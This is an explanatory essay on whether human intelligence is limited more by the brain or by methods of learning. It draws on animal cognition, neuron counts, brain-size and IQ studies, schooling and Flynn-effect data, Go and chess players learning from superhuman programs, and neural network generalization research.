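In one of their experiments, people watched the corners of an octagon light up one after another and then reproduced the order. Every sequence had eight locations, which is more than most people can remember. People made errors on over half of the irregular sequences but did much better on zigzags and squares, where they could often anticipate the rest after three to five locations. Two squares in a row, for example, can be described by the short program "twice: four times: turn by 90 degrees". The length of a sequence's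 shortest program predicted how hard the sequence was. Preschoolers could also anticipate locations, as could Mundurucu adults in the Amazon with little or no schooling, so formal teaching is an unlikely cause.

This is good evidence that people compress what they see into programs. But Cantlon and Piantadosi's model also compresses what it sees into programs, and it needs only enough memory to get started. The disagreement is therefore over whether other animals could do the same with more capacity. In *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* (2021), Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues tested whether people and baboons could find the odd one out among six four-sided shapes. People found it more easily when the other shapes were regular, such as squares, but baboons did not. According to The New York Times, the baboons could pick out an apple among slices of watermelon,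 but their performance collapsed with regular polygons. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the results striking but said that apes would have to be tested before anyone could make a claim about human uniqueness.

Remembering a single square takes little memory, so the baboons' failure is hard to explain with the capacity theory. In 2025 Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder reported in *Crows recognize geometric regularity* that two carrion crows could find the intruder and did better with regular shapes, which is hard to reconcile with Dehaene's view. Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite macaques that grouped symbols hierarchically after extra training, although people did so without it.

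The psychologist Michael Tomasello and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich put more weight on culture. Tomasello emphasises skills that appear early in childhood, such as sharing attention and understanding what others intend, which let children learn from other people. Henrich emphasises the knowledge and skills that accumulate as each generation copies the last. One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate foods that included nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared correctly. The explorers ate nardoo without the full preparation, and both died. Their human brains and European education did not give them a procedure that other people had worked out over generations.

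Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that apes do not reach a child's level even with plenty of social contact with people, so they must also learn differently. They add that learning from others is demanding because a demonstration happens once, at someone else's pace, and the learner has to remember it. The two accounts are partly compatible, since culture could have favoured people with more capacity to absorb it as it accumulated.

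### Children and apes on the same tests

To separate the three accounts, an experimenter could compare children with apes that have the same memory span for irregular sequences and learn arbitrary rules at the same speed. The accounts then disagree about what else the children should do better:

| Account | Where the children should still be ahead |
|---|---|
| General capacity | Nowhere |
| Composing symbols | On regular shapes and sequences, even short ones |
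| Cultural learning | When they learn from someone else, but not when they learn alone |

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, came close to this design without planning to match anyone. They gave 16 kinds of task to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as following a reward as it moved under cups. The social tasks involved copying a solution, communicating and working out what someone was trying to do. The average scores were:

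| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on tasks about the physical world, but the children scored twice as high on the social tasks. According to Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*, Herrmann said the result contradicts the idea that humans are cleverer at everything simply because their brains are three times bigger.

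However, the tests that produced equal scores may be too insensitive to measure general capacity. When researchers gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, the monkeys did about as well as the apes, although they have far fewer cortical neurons than chimpanzees. The social tasks also favoured the children, because a human demonstrated or communicated in all of them, so the chimpanzees had to understand a member of another species.

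Cantlon and Piantadosi repeat the suggestion that an ape can do anything a child can do until the child is about three. If so, their theory predicts the equal physical scores at two and a half, and a gap on the same test a few years later. The children's social lead is harder for them to explain. They could attribute it to the extra memory needed to learn from others, but following a pointing finger takes little memory. Herrmann's results therefore favour a specific social advantage in early childhood, but they don't show whether general capacity matters more later.

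### Counting neurons

Cantlon and Piantadosi identify capacity with the number and density of neurons in the cortex. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates such numbers by dissolving brain tissue into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float freely, and counting the nuclei in small samples. Her estimates, some of which rely on extrapolation for the apes, are roughly these:

| | Whole brain | Cerebral cortex |
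|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 6 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. People have two to three times as many neurons in the cortex as other great apes. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Primates pack neurons much more tightly than rodents do. She estimates that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

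The cortical neuron count ranks these four species plausibly, but it would rank the long-finned pilot whale above humans. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the whale's neocortex has 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human figure. The count also can't explain the leap that Cantlon and Piantadosi place between ages three and five, because people have nearly all their cortical neurons at birth. They call what grows in those years "functional" capacity. It could include better connections between neurons, which mature with age, but also words and concepts, which come from other people and are therefore a product of the method.

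Wack (2026) disputes the idea of scaling more directly. He argues that rodents, primates, humans and whales have brains organised in different ways, and that adding neurons to one kind does not turn it into another. As evidence he cites a rule relating ion channel density to neuron size, which holds in nine of the ten mammal species studied. Human neurons, the exception, have fewer channels than the rule predicts, which he thinks frees energy for long-distance wiring. His four levels of intelligence are a theoretical proposal, but the ion channel data show that human brains differ in the properties of their neurons as well as the number.

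### Twelve human neurons and twelve rat neurons

Human neurons also have larger dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (2026), the dendrites of a neuron in the upper layers of the cortex total 11.6 millimetres on average in humans, compared with 5.5 in rodents. Idan Segev and Michael London's group at the Hebrew University asked whether neurons with larger dendrites compute more. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues describe the study in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, which PNAS published in 2026 under another title.

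They built computer models of 12 human and 12 rat neurons from reconstructions of real cells and fed each model random inputs. They then trained an artificial network of fixed size to predict, for every millisecond, whether the neuron would fire. The worse the network did, the more complex they judged the neuron to be. Their index is

$$\text{FCI} = \frac{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1 - \text{AUC})\big)}{2}$$

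where AUC is the chance that the network rates a random millisecond with a pulse above a random millisecond without one. The index is 0 when AUC is 0.999 and 1 when it is 0.9. Human neurons averaged 0.38 and rat neurons 0.22.

The averages correspond to an AUC of about 0.994 for human neurons and 0.997 for rat neurons, so the network ranked about 6 pairs in a thousand wrongly for the human cells and 3 for the rat cells. The group's data page, *FCI neuron TCNs* on Hugging Face, gives values above 0.99 for all 24 neurons. A small network can therefore imitate both kinds very well, though it makes about twice as many errors on the human ones.

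About three quarters of the variation in the index was associated with the total surface area of the dendrites. Synapses also affected the index, and those in the human models responded more steeply when many inputs arrived together. When the researchers gave all 24 neurons rat synapses, the gap between human and rat neurons shrank but remained statistically significant (p = 0.022). The synapse settings come from earlier measurements, and Aizenbud and colleagues cite a study that disagrees with some of them. They also left out the ion channels that amplify signals within the dendrites, because too little is known about them in human cells. The index values depend on the chosen network, although networks with two or seven layers ranked a subset of the neurons in nearly the same order.

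The study included no apes, which is its main limit for comparing them with humans. A chimpanzee neuron might also score 0.38, and then the result would not help explain what separates the two species. A neuron can also be hard to imitate without being useful. A cell that fired at random would compute nothing, yet it would have an AUC of 0.5 and an index of 1.35, far above any neuron in the study. Some evidence suggests that large dendrites do help. In 2018 Natalia Goriounova and colleagues found that neurosurgery patients with higher IQ scores had neurons with larger dendrites. But larger neurons take up more room, so a brain of a given size can hold fewer of them.

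### Brain volume and test scores

Brain size also varies among people, and those with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. In 2022 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Different ways of analysing the data gave values between 0.10 and 0.37, mostly in the mid-0.20s. A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for $0.24^2 \approx 6\%$ of the variance in scores. The largest single study, by Gideon Nave and colleagues, found a lower correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test among 13,608 British adults.

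Part of such a correlation could come from family circumstances, if well-fed children grow larger brains and also attend better schools. James Lee and colleagues therefore compared siblings in 2019. The sibling with the larger brain still tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correction for measurement error. This suggests that brain size, or something closely tied to it, has a small effect of its own.

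The effect is much too small to explain the gap between species. Brain volume varies between people with a standard deviation of roughly 10% of the average, so a person whose brain is 10% larger than average would score about $0.24 \times 15 = 3.6$ points higher. A chimpanzee's brain is around 400 cubic centimetres and a human's around 1,300, a difference of about seven human standard deviations. If each of those standard deviations lowered the score by the same 3.6 points, a person with a chimpanzee-sized brain would score about 75. People with that score speak in full sentences, which no other ape does. Either the relationship becomes much steeper at smaller sizes, as the capacity theory would allow, or something other than volume accounts for most of the gap.

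The 6% figure describes how well differences in brain volume predict differences in scores, not how much of the limit on human intelligence comes from the brain. If everyone's brain were the same size, the correlation would vanish, but that size could still limit everyone. Volume is also a crude measure of a brain. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, but men and women have nearly equal average IQ scores.

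### How far genes could raise the ceiling

The physicist Stephen Hsu, who later co-founded an embryo-testing company, argued from genetic differences between people that human intelligence is far below its biological limit. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he estimates that about 10,000 genetic variants influence intelligence, each very slightly, and that their effects mostly add up. Nobody has more than a fraction of the favourable variants.

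A simplified calculation shows where this leads. Suppose that there are 10,000 such variants, that all have equal effects, and that the favourable version of each makes up half the copies in the population. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so a person has 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{4}} \approx 71$. Someone with all 20,000 would be $10{,}000/71 \approx 141$ standard deviations above the genetic average. If genes account for half the variance in scores, this becomes

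$$141 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 100$$

standard deviations of the scores themselves. Hsu arrives at about the same number, which would be more than 1,000 IQ points. For comparison, the highest score one would expect among the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived is about 6.7 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 200.

Hsu doubts that IQ scores that high mean anything, and claims only that the ability would far exceed anyone's so far. He points out that breeders have shifted the averages of plant and animal traits by many standard deviations, including about 30 for the oil content of maize. Evolution could have left so much potential unused because each variant has too small an effect for selection to act on it strongly, or because larger and more active brains used too much energy.

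Hsu's extrapolation assumes that genetic effects keep adding up far beyond anything observed. Suppose ability instead follows the straight line near the average but levels off at 10 standard deviations, as in the curve $10 \tanh(x/10)$. Someone whom the line puts 3 standard deviations above average would be at 2.9 on the curve. No study of living people could easily detect that difference, but where the line reaches 100, the curve gives only 10. Even that ceiling is above the best person so far, so Hsu's claim that there is room for improvement is much safer than his estimate of how much.

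Favourable variants may also do harm. Breeders who selected chickens for fast growth produced birds with weak legs and failing hearts. Variants that each raise test scores a little might together leave too little energy for the rest of the body, or disturb the brain's development. Selection experiments in animals show that some traits can change a great deal, but intelligence may not change as easily, because a brain has to keep thousands of interacting parts in balance, while a maize breeder only has to keep the plant alive.

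A genetic effect also doesn't have to work through the brain's fixed architecture. A variant that makes a child enjoy reading will raise test scores where there are books, but might have no effect without them. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues used the DNA of three million people to predict 12 to 16% of the differences in how long people stay in education. When they compared relatives, the direct effect of a person's own genes was little more than half of the association. Much of the rest may reflect parents, who shape a child's home as well as passing on their genes. Some of the potential improvement that Hsu attributes to better brains may therefore be achievable through better teaching.

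## Better teaching: schooling, rising test scores, and Go and chess after superhuman programs

A population's genes change little over a few generations, while its schools, books and training methods can change completely. Historical comparisons can therefore show what happens when methods change and the brain stays nearly the same, which comparisons between species can't do. The evidence comes from schooling, a century of intelligence tests, and Go and chess, where people began learning from programs that play better than any human.

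### What another year of school adds

People who stay in school longer score higher on intelligence tests, but children who do well on such tests also tend to stay in school longer. To separate the two effects, researchers look for cases in which something other than ability decides how much schooling a person gets. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 142 estimates from 42 data sets, which covered over 600,000 people according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*. They distinguished three research designs, whose average results *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives as follows:

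| Who is compared | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 IQ points |
| People who did and did not have to stay for an extra year of basic schooling | 2.06 IQ points |
| People with similar earlier scores, some of whom took another year of higher education | 1.20 IQ points |

The first design works because two children born a day apart can start school a year apart. Any large difference between them at age eight is then probably due to school. The second design relies on changes in the law. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, and different areas made the change at different times, essentially at random. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of over 100,000 men who took an intelligence test at 19, when they entered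 military service. The study estimated the benefit at 3.7 points per year of school.

The third design is the weakest, because an earlier test measures ability imperfectly. Suppose that future students have an average true ability of 110 and other people 100, that university adds nothing, and that a fifth of the variation in test scores within each group is due to luck. A future student who scores 105 was probably unlucky, and the best estimate of their ability is $110 - 0.8 \times 5 = 106$. For a non-student with the same score, it is $100 + 0.8 \times 5 = 104$. The student will therefore score about 2 points higher on a later test, even though university added nothing. Spread over three years of study, that is 0.67 points a year, more than half of the 1.20 in the table. *A formal model* raises the possibility, for this kind of reason, that higher education has no effect at all.

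The estimates for basic schooling are more trustworthy, but they come from comparing slightly more school with slightly less. They don't show whether the gains add up over a school career, so they don't justify multiplying 5 points by twelve years to get 60. They also don't show how long early starters stay ahead once the others have had as much schooling.

In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) compared the effects of schooling and genes in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. Two years of school made a larger difference to test scores than either family circumstances or a genetic score that predicts cognitive ability. School helped children with low and high genetic scores about equally, so the effects of schooling and genes add up here, unlike the effects in the invented table of small and large machines. But such genetic scores capture only a small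 part of the differences between brains.

School raised the children's working memory scores as well as their knowledge and reasoning. This may not conflict with the finding that adults do not gain extra chunks through practice, because children's capacity is still growing and their scores can also rise when they learn to rehearse or group the items.

### Twenty-nine points in a century

Average test scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples from 31 countries with almost 4 million participants. Between 1909 and 2013, scores on full test batteries rose by 0.28 points a year, which adds up to

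$$0.28 \times 104 \approx 29\ \text{points}$$

or about two standard deviations. By the standards of 2013, the average person of 1909 would have scored 71. Extrapolating the link between brain volume and IQ in a straight line gave a person with a chimpanzee-sized brain a score of about 75. A century of history therefore moved scores further than that calculation would predict from a threefold difference in brain size.

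Genes cannot explain such a fast rise in scores. One proposed genetic explanation was that people increasingly had children with partners from outside their own communities, which can improve some inherited traits. Pietschnig and Voracek cite estimates that this could add at most about 3 points in 50 years, but scores rose by about 14. Familiarity with tests explains some of the rise, but substantial gains remain after researchers correct for changes in how people take tests. Schooling cannot be the whole explanation either, because scores also rose among children too young for school.

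Better food and less disease may also have raised scores. If better-fed children grow better brains, that part of the gain comes from the brain rather than from teaching. Scores rose by 0.72 points a year between the world wars but by only 0.21 a year during the Second World War. Pietschnig and Voracek suspect that hunger and stress slowed the rise, but they did not test this. The 29-point rise is therefore an upper limit on what better teaching contributed.

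The rise has since slowed. Scores on tests of knowledge grew by only 0.04 points a year between 1987 and 2011, and *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* uses Swedish records to show that, among men born there between 1951 and 1967, those with higher scores had more children. This contradicts some researchers' genetic explanation for the decline, which was that less able people were having more children.

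Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested the genetic explanation more directly in 2018 by comparing brothers in Norwegian military records. They found the rise, the turning point and the fall in scores between brothers born in different years. If scores were falling because less able families had more children, these brothers should have scored about the same on average, since they come from the same family. The cause must therefore be a change in the families' environment.

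That change may have been limited to a few skills. In Norway, the decline began in the mid-1990s with arithmetic and vocabulary. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports two explanations: young people had come to rely on digital tools for calculation, and the vocabulary tests had become outdated. Lower scores on words that have gone out of use do not necessarily mean that conscripts have become worse at thinking.

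### General ability or particular skills

The same doubt applies to the rise. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single quantity, $g$, or general ability. In a simple model, a person's score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + s_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test depends on general ability and $s_i$ is the skill specific to that test. If only $g$ rises, by an amount $\Delta$, the average score on each test rises by $\lambda_i \Delta$. With a rise of 15 points in $g$, a test with $\lambda = 0.8$ gains 12 points and a test with $\lambda = 0.4$ gains 6. A general improvement should therefore be largest on the tests that depend most on $g$.

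Pietschnig and Voracek instead found smaller gains on the tests they class as depending most on $g$. Scores rose only 0.21 points a year on those tests, which measure knowledge, and 0.41 on reasoning puzzles. But many psychologists regard reasoning puzzles as some of the best measures of $g$. If those psychologists are right, the same figures are evidence for a general rise. Other studies conflict. One found larger gains on tests that depend more on $g$, two found smaller gains on them, and others found no relationship.

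In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied schooling using the records of 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten further tests at 70. A model in which education directly improved particular skills fitted the data better than one in which it worked through $g$. One would expect this result if schools mostly do what they aim to do, which is teach knowledge and procedures. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school could still improve reasoning indirectly, by teaching better strategies or by demanding more of memory and reasoning while they develop.

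Flynn attributed much of the rise to a change in habits of thought. Someone in 1900, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. On the test, saying that both are mammals earns full marks. The first answer shows no lack of intelligence, but modern schools and jobs reward people for sorting things into abstract categories. On this view, people learned a new strategy that helps with any problem that calls for such sorting.

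If Flynn is right, the 29-point gain, like S.F.'s 72 extra digits, is large and came mostly from the method, but is concentrated in what people practised. It shows that many people of 1909 could have done much better on these tests, but not that they could have become much better at every kind of thinking.

### Go after AlphaGo

An IQ score ranks people against one another, so it doesn't measure how far they all fall short of the best possible answer. In Go, computer programs now provide a standard much closer to the best possible play. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and within about a year programs of similar strength were available to players.

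Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used one such program, KataGo, to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The quality of the professional's move was

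$$100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the human move})$$

in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the professional's 52%, the professional's move scored 97.

The average quality of professional moves hardly changed for 66 years. It then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known paths earlier. Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before, and after 2016 these new moves came sooner. The new moves also got better. The figures below are percentage points relative to the other moves before AlphaGo:

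| | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| First new move in each game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, Go players lost an average of 0.61 points when they departed from known lines of play. Afterwards they lost only about 0.09, though novelty was still not an advantage in itself.

The improvement of 0.6 percentage points is per move, and a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If KataGo's estimates are right, a professional of the later period would be about 18 percentage points better off by move 60 than one who played to the old standard.

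Shin and colleagues checked whether players had achieved this by memorising the program's moves. When they excluded the roughly 40% of professional moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the quality of the remaining moves still rose. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21, so players in those games could not have memorised the answer. Replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's choices improved too, even though a memorised sequence would have run out at that point.

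They also checked the rise in novelty. New moves came earlier even when they differed from the program's choice. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games that a program had played against itself to the record, as if people had already seen them in 2016. The result hardly changed, although many of the players' new moves would no longer have counted as new if players were merely repeating moves the program had found.

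These tests make a purely rote explanation implausible, but they do not rule out a less literal kind of copying. A Go player can learn a local pattern from a program, such as a good reply to an attack in a corner, and use it on a board that nobody has seen before. Whether the players copied such patterns or understood the reasons for them matters little to the question of what limited them, because they played better with the same brains once they had a better teacher.

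*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that professionals who were serving in the South Korean army and had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while others who had access did. This is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement than the timing alone, which doesn't prove it. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues analysed nearly 750,000 professional moves in a separate study. According to University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, players made better decisions when they adopted strategies the program had suggested. The improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained more than older ones.

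A better source of instruction raised professionals' level of play within a few years, so the 66-year plateau was at least partly a limit of the method. Before 2016, someone could reasonably have taken the plateau as a sign that professionals had reached the limit of the human brain, since they had strong incentives, studied from childhood, and by the end of the period could search large databases of games.

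### A program that never saw a human game

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had first trained on games between strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began in 2017 with nothing but the rules and random weights. Its network took in a position and produced two things: $p$, a probability for each possible move, and $v$, a forecast of who would win. A search procedure used both to explore likely continuations, and it usually found better moves than the network had proposed. The program played against itself in this way and then adjusted the weights $\theta$ to reduce

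$$(z - v)^2 - \pi \cdot \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the actual result of the game and $\pi$ shows how often the search explored each move. The first term improves the forecasts, the second trains the network to propose the moves the search explored most, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improved the search, which gave the next round of training better moves to learn from.

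*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master was the version that had just defeated the world's top player, Ke Jie. That match does not isolate the effect of learning from human games, because the two programs differed in other ways too. David Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind ran a cleaner comparison in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). They trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within a day of training.

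With the same network design, imitating people therefore led to weaker play than learning from self-play. The human games taught the network both good moves and the profession's shared mistakes, and imitation gave it no way to tell them apart. Human students also try out moves and see who wins, but they too learn largely from what others play. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening move that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it poor, and it soon vanished from professional play.

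Beheim's analysis of 118,348 games played between people since 1600 suggests that Ke Jie was too harsh when he said, after his defeat, that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Beheim tracked the first two moves of each game and found that the choice of openings shifted briefly around 2018, but no new family of openings appeared. Self-taught programs also preferred many of the openings people had developed over the centuries. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a replay of games from the past 300 years, in which human moves increasingly matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero long before such programs existed. The share of matching moves then rose steeply after 2017.

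Beheim's and Shin's findings are compatible because they cover different parts of the game. Eight pairs of opening moves account for 90% of the games in Beheim's database, so players can keep the usual two moves and still play the next 58 much better. Human players had found sound opening moves but missed many improvements in the moves that followed.

### Chess and a lesson from AlphaZero

Chess players have had strong programs for much longer, and the effect was more gradual. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 juniors and the top 20 seniors. The best players improved slowly as the programs did. The best juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet became common. But the best players showed no visible further gain when programs based on neural networks arrived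 in the late 2010s.

One reason may be that the new programs taught chess players less than they taught Go players. Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs were far weaker than professionals, so the new ones were the first that professionals could learn much from. Chess programs were already much stronger than any human. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero his hero and said in 2019 that it had changed his style. He went 125 games without a loss between 2018 and 2020, but the measured quality of his moves in 2018 and 2019 was no higher than at his peak in 2012 and 2013.

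Watching a program play may also be a poor way to learn the concepts it uses. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract these concepts from inside AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. The researchers first collected positions in which two late versions of the program chose different moves, because these positions were likely to involve concepts it learned only near the end of training.

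For each position, AlphaZero's search had preferred one line of play and rejected others. At every step $t$ of a line, the network is in some internal state, a long list of numbers $z_t$. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ in this space, with as few non-zero entries as possible, along which the preferred line scored higher throughout:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

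The plus sign marks the preferred line and the minus sign a rejected one. They also reversed the inequality to find ideas that a line of play avoids. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and collected other positions where it separated good lines from bad ones.

The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught, and eliminated 97.6% of them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. A concept counted as teachable if the earlier version improved on the positions it had not seen. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less.

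The last filter tested whether the remaining concepts were new. The researchers described each one twice, once with patterns from AlphaZero's games and once with the same number of patterns from games between grandmasters. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns described it better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each player worked on three or four. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

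| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this one had not thought to combine them here.

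The study is small and has no control group of grandmasters who tried the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions to the first. The players may therefore have improved simply because they learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call their result a proof of concept. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But the results vary so much between concepts that the standard error across the 13 should be at least 0.3. The average gain would then be at most about three standard errors above zero, rather than seven.

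### The gap that remains

The best human players now play better than their predecessors and still lose to the programs. Go and chess players use Elo ratings, in which a difference of $D$ points gives the weaker side an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

per game, with a draw counting as half a point. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. At a difference of 1,285 points, the best human would expect to win about one game in 1,600. In chess, the version of the Stockfish program that Bilalić and colleagues used is rated about 700 points above Carlsen, who would expect to score less than 2 points in 100 games. Both figures are rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

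This gap doesn't measure how much of the limit comes from the brain, because Go professionals have learned from programs for only about ten years, and the players who improved most were young. Children who learn from such programs from the start may go further than professionals who had to unlearn old habits. The grandmasters in Schut's study saw only a few examples of each concept, and in chess a single new idea may apply in few positions. As with digit span, a gain from better teaching proves that the method was a limit, but the gain may stop for reasons other than the limits of the brain.

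Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network played well below the level of the best professionals. Silver and his colleagues report that it had a rating of 3,055 and that search added more than 2,000 points. A machine can examine thousands of positions before each move, while a person examines perhaps a few dozen, and teaching can't make neurons that need about 10 milliseconds per step search that fast. Much of the gap between people and the program may therefore come from the speed of the hardware and not from ideas that people have failed to learn.

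The comparison is slightly unfair to the network, since professionals also look ahead before they move. A better test would limit the program to examining as many positions as a professional does. If it then lost to the best players, its advantage would come mainly from speed. If it still won, it would be evaluating positions better than they do, and people might be able to learn some of that judgement.

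## Neural networks: limits that training removed and limits that stayed

DeepMind compared two Go networks that had the same design but different training. Other researchers have made similar comparisons on tasks that networks supposedly could not do at all, changing either the training or the design and keeping the other the same.

### New combinations of familiar words

Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property of thought *systematicity* and argued in 1988 that neural networks cannot explain it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the argument with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind that builds sentences from the symbols a, b and R automatically has all four. A network could store them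 as four unrelated items, and then nothing in its design would explain why it has all four rather than three.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks are not systematic by default, though they did not deny that engineers could build one that behaves systematically. In their view, people are systematic because of their fixed architecture, while a network would have to get its systematicity from the method used to produce it.

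Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the question into a test called SCAN in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network has to translate commands such as "walk twice" into actions (WALK WALK). They tested recurrent networks, which read one word after another. According to the summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample of all commands. They did very poorly when the answer was longer than any in training, or when they had to combine a verb they had seen only on its own with words such as "twice". According to *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), the networks did not represent the new verb in the same way as verbs they knew, so what they had learned about "walk" did not carry over.

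Changing the design helped only a little. Convolutional networks did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* reports that their errors were not systematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also failed with ordinary training.

### Training on 100,000 small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept the transformer and changed the training. They generated 100,000 small artificial languages, each with worked examples and new phrases to translate. Word meanings changed between languages, so the network could not memorise them and had to infer them from the examples. Its weights stayed fixed after this training.

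They then gave the network and 25 people a language new to both. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Blicket" puts the circle after it between two copies of the circle before it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. The people and the network had to infer these rules from 14 examples.

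| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that translated each word separately | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The match in the first row is close partly because Lake and Baroni included typical human mistakes in the training, at about the rate people make them. When the best-trained network gave only its most likely answer, it was right every time.

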